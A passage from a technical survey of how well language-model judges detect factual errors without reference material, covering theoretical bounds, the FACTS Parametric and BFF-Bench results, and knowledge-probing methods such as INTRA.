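The model has two free parameters and can fit any pair of rates in which the detection rate is higher, so the good fit above is not evidence that the model is true. A proper test would ask one judge to flag more readily, then less readily. If the model is right, both rates should change by the same amount. If the judge has degrees of confidence, the detection rate should rise more at first, because the first few extra flags would land mostly on false segments.

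The model also assumes that the judge knows as much about false segments as about correct ones. This is doubtful, because chatbots tend to make mistakes about things that are rarely written about. If the judge knows the facts behind a share *k*₁ of the false segments and *k*₂ of the correct ones, the difference between the two rates is

(1 − *g*)*k*₁ + *g* *k*₂.

GPT-4's *g* was near zero, so its 0.21 mostly measures what it knew about the false segments. It may have known far more about the correct ones.

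**False beliefs.** Suppose a judge is sure of something false about a share *b* of the segments, and a share *m* of the false segments among these make the same mistake. The judge approves those and rejects the other false ones, along with every correct segment that conflicts with its belief. The difference between the rates becomes *k* − *bm*. For example, a judge that believes Barbara Liskov was the first woman with a computer science doctorate will approve ChatGPT's sentence about her, but will still reject a sentence that names some other wrong person. False beliefs therefore lower balanced accuracy most when the judge and the writer have learned the same mistake, and they can push it below 50%.

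**Partial knowledge.** A judge that has never heard of Mary Kenneth Keller could reject the Liskov sentence if it knew only that some woman earned the degree before 1968. If such knowledge rules out a share *r* of the false segments the judge would otherwise guess about, the difference rises to *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *g*)*r*. Plausible errors have a low *r* because partial knowledge rarely rules them out.

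**Clues in the text.** Some false segments contradict themselves or have a telltale style, such as a citation with a suspiciously generic title. The same formula applies, but *r* is now the share of false segments that carry such a clue minus the share of correct segments that also carry one. In FELM's reasoning domain, *k* for GPT-4 is 0.41 with the plain prompt and 0.55 with chain of thought, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 in science. Most of the reasoning figure must come from working through the text rather than recalling facts.

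These changes can be large. The table starts from the judge with *k* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.1, and the shares are invented.

| Change to the model | Difference between the rates | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 75% |
| False beliefs about 20% of segments, always matching the writer's mistake | 0.30 | 65% |
| False beliefs about 20% of segments, matching a quarter of the time | 0.45 | 72.5% |
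| Partial knowledge that rules out 40% of the remaining false segments | 0.68 | 84% |
| Clues in 40% of the remaining false segments and 10% of the remaining correct ones | 0.635 | 82% |

So the 0.21 for GPT-4 measures how well it could separate false segments from correct ones. It could be higher or lower than the share of facts that GPT-4 knew, and only a separate test of that knowledge could show which.

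### Why a better prompt cannot supply a missing fact

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, puts the limit in a more general form. Let *T* be whether a claim is true, let *Z* be everything that the judge has to go on (the text it reads and its trained weights), and let *V* be its verdict. If the judge computes *V* from *Z* alone, then

I(*T*; *V*) ≤ I(*T*; *Z*),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing can lose information about the truth but cannot add any.

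To see why, suppose Keller was the first woman with the degree in one possible world and Liskov was in another. If the judge's training text and the sentence in front of it are identical in both worlds, the judge will give each verdict with the same probability in both. Any argument that leads it to the right answer in one world will lead it to the wrong answer in the other. Longer reasoning or a vote over repeated verdicts doesn't help, since both use the same *Z*.

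The difference between the judge's detection and false-alarm rates also can be no larger than the total variation distance between the distributions of the information available to the judge for false claims and for true ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. In the simple model it equals *k*, so balanced accuracy cannot exceed (1 + *k*) ÷ 2, whatever the default verdict.

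Kumar and colleagues apply the inequality to judges that see an answer without its source, and treat the judge's own knowledge as a second, "partial and unreliable" channel. They tested three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims labelled against documents. Balanced accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents and from 77.5% to 79.5% with them. The labels record agreement with a document, so the gap between judging with and without documents is probably larger here than for claims about the world, where a stronger judge's knowledge is more useful. Support for the wider theory is mixed. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before their experiments and tested 81 of them, of which 32 met the standard they had set.

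The inequality doesn't restrict what a judge can learn in training. It also doesn't guarantee that a judge uses what it has learned, so real verdicts can fall well short of the limit. Reasoning can help by drawing out what is already implicit in *Z*, as when a judge works out that New Year's Day cannot fall on the 13th. Search results, or answers sampled from other models, add new information to *Z* and so can raise the limit.

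### Errors in writing and errors in judging

A judge and a chatbot depend on the same kind of stored knowledge, which suggests that their errors are related. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves such a relation for **base models**, which have not yet gone through post-training. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

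They start from a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts *V* and errors *E*. The training distribution *p* contains only valid texts. The base model assigns its own probability *q*(*x*) to each text *x*, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to *E*. Next comes a classification test, "Is it valid?". Half of its items are valid texts drawn from *p*, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The base model serves as the classifier, and a text counts as valid if *q*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of items that it misclassifies, then

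err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the total probability that the training distribution gives them. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining makes δ small.

The bound follows from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*| and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid text, the model has given too little probability to valid text, and apart from the two correction terms, the missing probability must have gone to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half of the test.

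In the simple model, a judge misclassifies (1 − *k*) ÷ 2 of such a balanced test. If the base model's cut-off misclassifies the same share, the bound becomes err ≳ 1 − *k*. A calibrated base model that can tell valid from invalid for only 60% of the facts it writes about will then produce errors at least about 40% of the time.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a calibrated model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets at most 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364 (one divided by the number of wrong dates). The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one. For this fact *k* is 0 and *g* is 1.

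Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such gaps are, for facts that follow no pattern and so cannot be worked out from other facts. They define the **singleton rate**, sr, as the share of the *N* training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*ᶜ| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where min|*E*ᶜ| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). If a fifth of the birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The correction for sample size matters. It is about 12 percentage points at a million examples and 1.5 points at a hundred million.

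The singletons are used to estimate how much the training data lacks altogether, by a method due to Alan Turing. If many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. The singletons themselves need not be the facts that the model gets wrong. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of this result, which left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know".

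The main inference from these results for real judges is that a closed-book judge is least able to catch the errors a chatbot makes because the chatbot lacked a fact. Judges and chatbots learn from much the same public text, so they tend to lack the same rare facts. Both should have little trouble with facts that recur in that text, such as the capitals of countries.

The theorem itself is narrower than that:

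- It runs in one direction. A model that classifies badly must write errors, but a model that writes many errors may still classify well. Frequent mistakes by a chatbot therefore don't prove that it would be a poor judge.
- The errors in the test are random, and a judge has to deal with errors that another model found plausible. A model could do well on random wrong birthdays and badly on FELM.
- The classifier is a cut-off on a base model's probabilities. A chat model that answers a prompt is a different instrument, and post-training can upset its calibration.
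- The training text contains no errors. Real training text does, and the wrong answer about Liskov is an example. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates in that case.

The theorem also doesn't make false statements inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a system with a fixed database of answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. A judge could do the same and leave many claims undecided, but FELM's prompts don't allow that verdict, so the judge needs a default. For question-answering tests, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions. These would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" loses none. At *t* = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. A judge's prompt could likewise state the penalties for a false alarm and a missed error, so that its default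 would no longer depend on which model is used.

### Learning from true statements alone

Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked when an algorithm could learn from examples to detect false statements. The true statements form an unknown set *K*, which is one of a known list of candidate sets, and *G* is the set of everything the chatbot might output. An adversary shows the detector the members of *K* one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every member. The detector can check whether any statement belongs to a given candidate set or to *G*. After each example, it declares whether *G* contains anything outside *K*, and it succeeds if its declarations are all correct from some point on.

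Karbasi and colleagues proved that the detector can succeed exactly when it could also work out which candidate set is *K*. If an algorithm can identify *K*, the detector can check more and more of the chatbot's statements against *K*. To prove the converse, they treat each candidate set as if it were a chatbot and run the detector on it. They discard candidates that lack one of the examples, and the detector eventually rejects those that contain statements outside *K*. The first candidate left on the list is then *K*.

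Dana Angluin had already shown in 1980 that identification is possible exactly when each candidate set has a finite "tell-tale" subset, such that no other candidate both contains the tell-tale and lies entirely inside that set.

A simple list without this property shows the difficulty. Suppose all possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or all but one are. The chatbot asserts every statement. After any finite number of true examples, the detector still can't tell whether a statement it hasn't seen is false or is true but hasn't been shown yet. Whenever the detector decides that one is false, the adversary can present the missing statement as a true example and hold back another.

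Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection becomes possible for every countable list of candidate sets if the examples include false statements labelled as false. They take this as support for training on human feedback. It also suggests that labelled errors such as those in FELM could be more useful for building a detector than extra true text.

For an actual judge, the implications depend on the type of claim. Suppose every question has exactly one right answer and each candidate set contains exactly one answer to each question. Then no candidate set lies inside another, so Angluin's condition holds and true statements are enough for detection. A judge that learns that Keller was the first woman with the degree can also infer that Liskov was not. Claims that something exists are harder. A list of real papers or software packages, however long, does not show that an unlisted one is invented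 unless the judge knows that the list is complete. This reasoning goes beyond what Karbasi and colleagues prove, but it suggests that fabricated citations are the harder case for a judge that has seen only true text.

The framework also differs from practice in that the detector gives one verdict on the whole chatbot and never has to say which sentence is false. Success "in the limit" can take arbitrarily long, so a possibility result doesn't guarantee a usable judge. An impossibility result also doesn't rule out a judge that is right 90% of the time. In the proof with labelled errors, the detector only checks whether the chatbot would assert any statement on a growing list of known falsehoods. It doesn't generalise from one falsehood to another, so it may have to wait until the list includes one that the chatbot asserts. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector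 needs, whether the result holds when some labels are wrong, and whether it would be easier to detect only that the density of false statements exceeds some threshold.

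## Experiments that compare what a judge knows with what it catches

The values of *k* in the simple model come from the judges' verdicts alone, so they cannot show that judges miss errors because they lack knowledge. To test that, researchers have to measure a judge's knowledge separately and check whether the judge catches more errors about the things it knows.

### Four ways to measure a judge's knowledge

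The most direct way to measure what a judge knows is to ask it the question behind the response and grade its answer. A judge that names Mary Kenneth Keller has the fact it needs to reject ChatGPT's sentence about Liskov. But a judge that can't come up with Keller's name might still recognise it, and a judge that answers correctly once may have guessed. If the question has several steps, a wrong answer may come from an arithmetic mistake rather than missing knowledge. Each claim in a long response would also need its own question.

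Researchers can instead use a subject's popularity, for example the number of views of its Wikipedia page, on the assumption that models learn more about subjects that people write about more. This takes little effort and needs no answers from the judge. However, it gives every fact about a subject the same score. Liskov is much better known than Keller, so the sentence about Liskov would count as easy to check, even though many web pages get that fact wrong.

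Counting how often a fact appears in the judge's training text comes closer to the cause. But few developers publish that text, and a model can be trained on a fact without learning it. Counts can also mislead when the text contains mistakes, as the pages that name Liskov do.

Researchers can test a judge on events after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, because it almost certainly doesn't know about them. For claims about these events, *k* should be close to zero, so the verdicts mostly reflect the judge's default. It will approve invented news if it defaults to "correct" and reject real news if it defaults to "wrong". But cutoffs differ between models and are not exact, because developers may add newer text in later training. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives this as a reason for not building its search test from facts missing from the training data. A judge may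 also reject a true claim about a recent event only because it treats the date as being in the future.

### How much frontier models know without search

The FACTS suite includes FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test of single facts. Its 2,104 questions cover topics that many users ask about, but the team chose the rarest of those topics because popular ones made the questions too easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer to each question using search, and the team kept only questions whose answer Wikipedia supported. It then dropped every question that any of five open-weight models could answer without search. Three people checked each remaining question and answer. The questions include who played the harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan) and what the boiling point of triphosgene is.

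The table gives results for some of the 15 models the team tested in late 2025. The last column is 100% minus the other two, so it may include a few answers the grader could not classify.

| Model | Correct | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 34.9% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 7.9% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 11.3% | 45.5% |
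| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 5.1% | 64.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3% | 45.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 14.4% | 69.9% |

By March 2026 the best score had hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 78.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

Every answer is in Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in their training text. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro missed almost a quarter of the questions and GPT-5 missed more than four in ten. A researcher who assumed that the models knew these facts because they appear in the training data would have been wrong about a large share of them.

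The scores understate what the models know in general, because the team removed every question that at least one of the five open-weight models got right. They may also slightly favour Google's models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference answers and graded the responses. However, the human annotators could correct the reference answers, and a mixed panel of graders produced the same ranking. Google DeepMind (2025) published part of the suite, including half of the Parametric questions, so later models may have trained on those questions. Kaggle, which runs the leaderboard, keeps the other half private.

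Smaller versions of a model know much less. GPT-5 mini answered 16% correctly and GPT-5 answered 56%, with similar gaps between Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 and between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The developers don't publish model sizes, but the names and prices suggest which models are smaller. A later release date helped less than size, and GPT-5.1 scored 12.5 points below GPT-5. The gap between small and large models matters for closed-book detection because developers often choose a small, cheap model as the judge. The filter may exaggerate this gap, though, if small models tend to lack the same facts as the open-weight models used for filtering.

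Having no answer affects a judge differently from having a wrong one. GPT-5 mini declined to answer about two thirds of the questions. When judging answers to those questions, it would have nothing to compare them with and would fall back on its default verdict. Claude 4.5 Opus answered more than half of the questions incorrectly. Some of those answers were probably just guesses, but any that it believes would mislead it when it judges.

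If each model's share of correct answers were its *k*, the simple model would predict a balanced accuracy of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro as a judge of such facts, 78% for GPT-5, 65% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 58% for GPT-5 mini. The FACTS team did not test these predictions, since it asked the models for answers, not verdicts. Recognising a wrong name is often easier than recalling the right one, so real judges might do better. The scores also don't carry over to other material. Claude 4 Sonnet answered only a fifth of these questions, yet as a judge it reached 80.1% on FELM's sentences when it had sampled answers to compare. Many of FELM's errors concern reasoning or well-known subjects.

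### Grading answers to questions the judge can and cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured both knowledge and judging on the same questions. Their benchmark, BFF-Bench, has 160 business and finance questions, which financial analysts wrote from scratch together with worked answers. In a typical pair, the first question is how the accounting standard IFRS 16 treats leases of low-value assets, and the second is how a two-year lease of telephones would appear in a company's accounts. Each question took about an hour to write, clean and verify. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark whose reference answers GPT-4 had written. They found and corrected 15 of those 40 references that were wrong or badly reasoned, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

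Six models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three annotators labelled each response, and a response with any wrong part counted as wrong. All three agreed on only 54% of the responses. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% that had no clear majority for "correct" or "incorrect", so 1,036 responses remained for grading one at a time. They also built 604 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong response to the same question.

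Five of the six models then served as judges. Each reasoned step by step, and its verdict was the majority vote of five runs. It judged with no reference answer, with an answer it had written itself, or with the human answer. The judges had also answered the questions, so the labels on their own responses showed which questions each could answer. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right, Phi-4 52%, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B 46% each, and Yi 1.5 34B 36%.

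The table shows how well each judge agrees with the human labels on single responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The figures come from the April 2026 revision. Each cell gives kappa with no reference, then with the judge's own answer as the reference, then with the human answer.

| Judge | All questions | Questions the judge answered correctly | Questions the judge answered wrongly |
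|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.13 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 / 0.53 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.13 / 0.23 / 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.27 / 0.47 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.63 | 0.23 / 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 / 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.31 / 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.21 / 0.57 |

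Without a reference, no judge scored above 0.18 on questions it had answered wrongly. With the human answer, every judge scored at least 0.56 on those questions. Human answers helped the weakest judges so much that Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the annotators more (kappa 0.63) than GPT-4o did with its own answers (0.52). On pairs, the two were nearly equal, with an F1 of 0.85 for Qwen with human answers and 0.86 for GPT-4o with its own.

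A judge's own answer helps as a reference only if it is right. When GPT-4o judged pairs using its own answers as references, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. Krumdick and colleagues also tested other references on the questions that GPT-4o could answer. Kappa was 0.69 with human answers, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with an answer to an unrelated question, and 0.21 with a human answer edited to be wrong. So most of the benefit comes from the reference being correct, whoever wrote it.

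Knowing the answer was also not enough for good grading. On the questions they had answered correctly, the judges' kappa without a reference ranged from 0.23 to 0.62, and human answers still raised it in every case. This differs from the simple model, in which a judge that knows the fact always gives the right verdict.

A judge that sees the reference answers agrees with the human annotators partly because the annotators saw the same answers and were told to grade as if those were correct, even where they noticed an error. One finance question asks for the loan-to-value ratio of the top class of a set of securities. The reference answer is 34.5%, which comes from reducing the appraised value by the share of the risk that the issuer must keep before dividing. Dividing by the full appraised value gives 33.3%. The question mentions the retained share but does not tell the reader to subtract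 it, and an annotator following the instructions would have to mark 33.3% wrong. In cases like this the labels measure agreement with the reference, so a judge without it may know a good deal about finance and still disagree with them.

### Which way judges err when they do not know

Kappa reflects how often a judge and the annotators disagree, but not whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, examined this in two stages and in three languages. Their calibration experiments tested what the judge model knew about the task it would grade. Their sensitivity experiments varied whether the prompt contained the reference answer, and where. Without a reference, the judges tended to give incorrect answers credit. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions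 in some settings, and the new decisions generally agreed with human labels on the part of the data that was checked.

The 85% is the largest effect, not a typical one. It also depends on how many of the answers were wrong. A judge that approves everything would change 85% of its verdicts when given a reference if 85% of the answers are wrong, but only 20% if 20% are wrong. The figure therefore can't measure how little a judge knows. Some of the changes may also come from the position of the reference in the prompt, which has nothing to do with knowledge.

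Other work also suggests that judges are lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed from run to run, and the paper suggests that most responses look strong when a judge sees them in isolation. The judges rated general quality, so the results are only indirect evidence about factual errors.

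Not every judge is lenient. Vicuna-33B and Claude 4 Sonnet raised many false alarms on FELM, so the default verdict has to be measured for each judge and prompt. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge with references on a sample of the material before using it without references. Such a sample gives estimates of both *k* and *g* in the simple model.

### Does a larger judge catch more?

The results from *No Free Labels* give some support to the idea that larger judges do better mainly because they know more of the answers. With no reference, kappa rose with size, from 0.24 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.42 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, had 0.47. When the judges had the human answers, kappa no longer followed size, with Llama at 0.78, Phi-4 at 0.72 and GPT-4o at 0.68.

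Five judges are too few to settle the matter, and their ranking changed with the prompt. When Krumdick and colleagues repeated the test with a reworded prompt, Yi 1.5 34B fell from 0.38 to 0.22, below both smaller models. They found no meaningful variation between the prompts, which is fair for the effect of references but not for Yi's rank. Yi had also answered the fewest finance questions correctly of the five judges, so with the original prompt it graded better than Phi-4 while knowing less. GPT-4o sometimes overruled a reference, for example one that had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts. It was right to overrule that one, but a judge that trusts its own knowledge over a reference may also overrule a correct one.

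Kumar and colleagues found that more expensive judges did barely better. This doesn't count against an effect of judge size, because their labels recorded agreement with documents the judges had not seen.

### Hard questions or missing knowledge?

One explanation for the kappas in the table is that judges miss errors because they lack the facts. Another is that some questions are hard both to answer and to grade, perhaps because they are ambiguous or need long calculations. A judge would then do badly at both tasks without one causing the other.

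The comparison of the two groups of questions also has a statistical problem. Kappa depends on the share of responses that are correct, and that share is much lower for questions the judge got wrong, since other models tend to get them wrong too. The F1 and kappa values that Krumdick and colleagues report for GPT-4o with human answers suggest that about two thirds of the responses were correct on questions it had answered correctly and about one sixth on the others, assuming that it made both kinds of mistake equally often. A judge that approves 85% of correct responses and 40% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.46 if two thirds of the responses are correct and about 0.25 if one sixth are, although its skill is the same. GPT-4o's actual values were 0.46 and 0.16, with a margin of error of 0.14 on the second, so the change in the mix of responses could account for most of its drop. Llama's kappa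 fell from 0.62 to 0.13 and Phi-4's from 0.48 to 0.03, but the same calculation explains only about half of those drops.

The pairs avoid this problem, because each contains exactly one correct response. The table gives F1 on pairs.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
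| Phi-4 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

All five judges did much worse on pairs from questions they had answered wrongly, so answering and judging are linked, but part of the gap comes from the experiment's design. The judges graded their own responses as well as other models'. When a judge got a question wrong, its own response was wrong by definition, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges approved their own wrong responses more often than other models' wrong responses. Leaving out each judge's own responses would show how much of the gap remains.

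The stronger evidence comes from changing the information given to the judge while keeping the question and the response the same. The human answer raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the questions it had got wrong, so those questions were not simply hard to grade. A placebo, the answer to an unrelated question, barely helped, so the benefit does not come from having more text in the prompt. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) earlier reported that models which answered a question wrongly could still grade it accurately once they had the reference. Kumar and colleagues used the same kind of design for the models that write answers. On HaluEval's questions, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 32% and 45% correctly with no supporting material, 78% and 81% with half of it, and 93% and 95% with all of it. With irrelevant material, both got only 20%. The questions were equally hard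 throughout, so the difference comes from the information.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges' scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judges had learned. A judge's knowledge therefore affects its verdicts even when the prompt contains an answer.

None of these experiments separates missing facts from faulty reasoning. The references in BFF-Bench contain the full working as well as the final answer, so they supply the facts, the method and the arithmetic together. In the telephone lease question, a judge might know the accounting rule but forget that only nine months of the lease fall in the first year. It would then count as unable to answer, because the experiment tests whether a judge can solve the problem, which takes more than knowing the relevant facts.

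Questions like those in FACTS Parametric would make a cleaner test because they require only recall. Researchers could have models answer such questions, ask several judges to grade the same answers without a reference, and compare the judges that know a fact with those that don't. Differences in difficulty would cancel out because each comparison would be between verdicts on the same answer. One analysis in *No Free Labels* comes close to this. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, and which were therefore not impossible, agreement without a reference was 0.56 where the judge had also answered correctly and 0.22 where it had not. However, those questions still differed in difficulty and in the share of correct responses.

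Another experiment could compare how two versions of the same model, one trained before an event and one after it, judge the same claims about that event. If the newer version caught more false claims without rejecting more true ones, its new knowledge would be the likely reason, though it may also be a better judge in general. Testing both versions on claims about older events, which both had the chance to learn, would show how large that general improvement is.

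## Knowledge the judge has but does not use

When a judge answered a question wrongly, Krumdick and colleagues counted it as lacking the knowledge needed to grade other answers. But a wrong answer can have different causes, and so can a wrong verdict. Suppose a judge approves the sentence about Barbara Liskov:

- It may never have learned about Mary Kenneth Keller.
- It may have stored the fact in training but fail to recall it when it reads the sentence.
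- It may name Keller when asked directly and still approve the sentence, because its verdict does not reflect what it recalls.

Only new information helps in the first case. In the other two, better **elicitation** might be enough, meaning any method that gets a model to use what it already knows, such as a different prompt, longer reasoning or a classifier that reads the model's internal signals. In the simple model, the three cases multiply:

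*k* = *s* × *r* × *u*,

where *s* is the share of facts that the judge has stored, *r* is the share of those that it recalls, and *u* is the share of recalled facts that its verdict reflects. A judge with *s* = 0.9, *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.9 has a *k* of 0.65 and a balanced accuracy of 82%. Perfect elicitation would raise *k* to 0.9 and balanced accuracy to 95%.

### Facts that models store but do not recall

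Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured *s* and *r* separately for 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model had stored this fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage up to Paterson's name. With reasoning switched off, the model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing name. They counted the fact as stored if most of eight responses to either task were correct.

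To test recall, they removed the passage and asked the model four questions, two asking for the bassist and two for the band. The model had to answer all four correctly in most of its eight attempts.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without reasoning and 11–12% with it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall did not improve in the same way, and a growing share of the errors involved facts the model had stored.

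Gemini 3 Pro also failed to recall many of the facts it had stored about rare subjects. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. So frontier models may also have missed some questions in FACTS Parametric because they failed to recall facts they had stored.

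The scoring partly explains the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that answered each question correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others, would miss at least one for a quarter of the facts. The passage may also help a model infer an answer it has not stored, although Calderon and colleagues selected answers that are hard to guess. The facts come only from Wikipedia, which developers probably use heavily in training, so *s* is likely to be lower for other kinds of text.

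### Recognising a fact and producing it

A judge can sometimes check a claim without producing the true answer itself. If the claim is correct, the judge only has to recognise it. Partial knowledge, as described earlier, can also be enough to reject some false claims.

Calderon and colleagues found evidence of this difference in questions that reverse the order in which Wikipedia gives a fact. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions followed Wikipedia's order and 74% when they reversed it. When the models chose among four options, the reversed questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. The models had learned the link in both directions but often could not produce the answer when the question was reversed.

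In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the two abilities more directly. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored every answer in several ways and calculated how often each score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. One score was the probability that the model would generate the answer. Another, P(True), was the probability that the model would reply "True" when shown the question and the answer. P(True) ranked the answers better than the generation probability did for every model and question type.

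This advantage may be smaller for a judge than for a model choosing among options, because a false claim, unlike a multiple-choice question, does not show the right answer. The sentence about Liskov does not contain Keller's name, so a judge that would recognise the name never sees it. We therefore expect recognition to help a judge more in approving correct claims than in rejecting false ones. Asking the judge to write its own answer first might help. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, this raised agreement with the human labels for four of the five judges.

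### Information that does not reach the verdict

*Inside-Out* also tested a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. The probe ranked answers 40% better on average than P(True) and the other scores based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

For example, one question was which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same P(True), 0.98. The probe scored them 0.465 and 0.065. It also ranked both versions of the correct answer above all four wrong ones, so the activations contained information that the model's verdict did not use.

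The probe's training questions did not reveal the test answers, so the probe must have relied on information in the model. That information need not be the fact itself. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a classifier can succeed by detecting that a model is uncertain, even if the model does not contain the right answer. They compared answers to the same question partly to reduce this problem.

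### INTRA and the 2026 comparison

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested whether such signals help with claims from any source. They compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. Three datasets contain simple statements about cities, companies and other subjects, built from templates. Two contain claims that people wrote, one of them in 25 languages. The other four contain claims generated by language models, some about rarely viewed subjects and some extracted from long responses.

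The simplest methods use the probability that the model assigns to the words of the claim. Others ask the model for a verdict or train a probe. Vazhentsev and colleagues introduced a probe called INTRA.

1. **Pool the tokens.** At each layer *l*, the model represents every token *y*ᵢ of the claim as a vector, **h**ₗ(*y*ᵢ), called its hidden state. INTRA combines these vectors into one:

   **h**ₗ(*y*) = Σᵢ αₗ,ᵢ **h**ₗ(*y*ᵢ), with αₗ,ᵢ = exp(θ · **h**ₗ(*y*ᵢ)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(θ · **h**ₗ(*y*ⱼ)).

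   The learned vector θ determines which tokens get the most weight. The weights add up to 1.

2. **Classify at each layer.** A linear classifier with learned weights **W** turns the combined vector into a probability that the claim is true:

   *p*ₗ = σ(**W** · **h**ₗ(*y*)),

   where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

3. **Combine the layers.** INTRA puts the probabilities from different layers on a common scale, written *q*, and adds them with learned weights βₗ and a constant *b*:

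   INTRA(*y*) = Σₗ βₗ *q*(*p*ₗ) + *b*.

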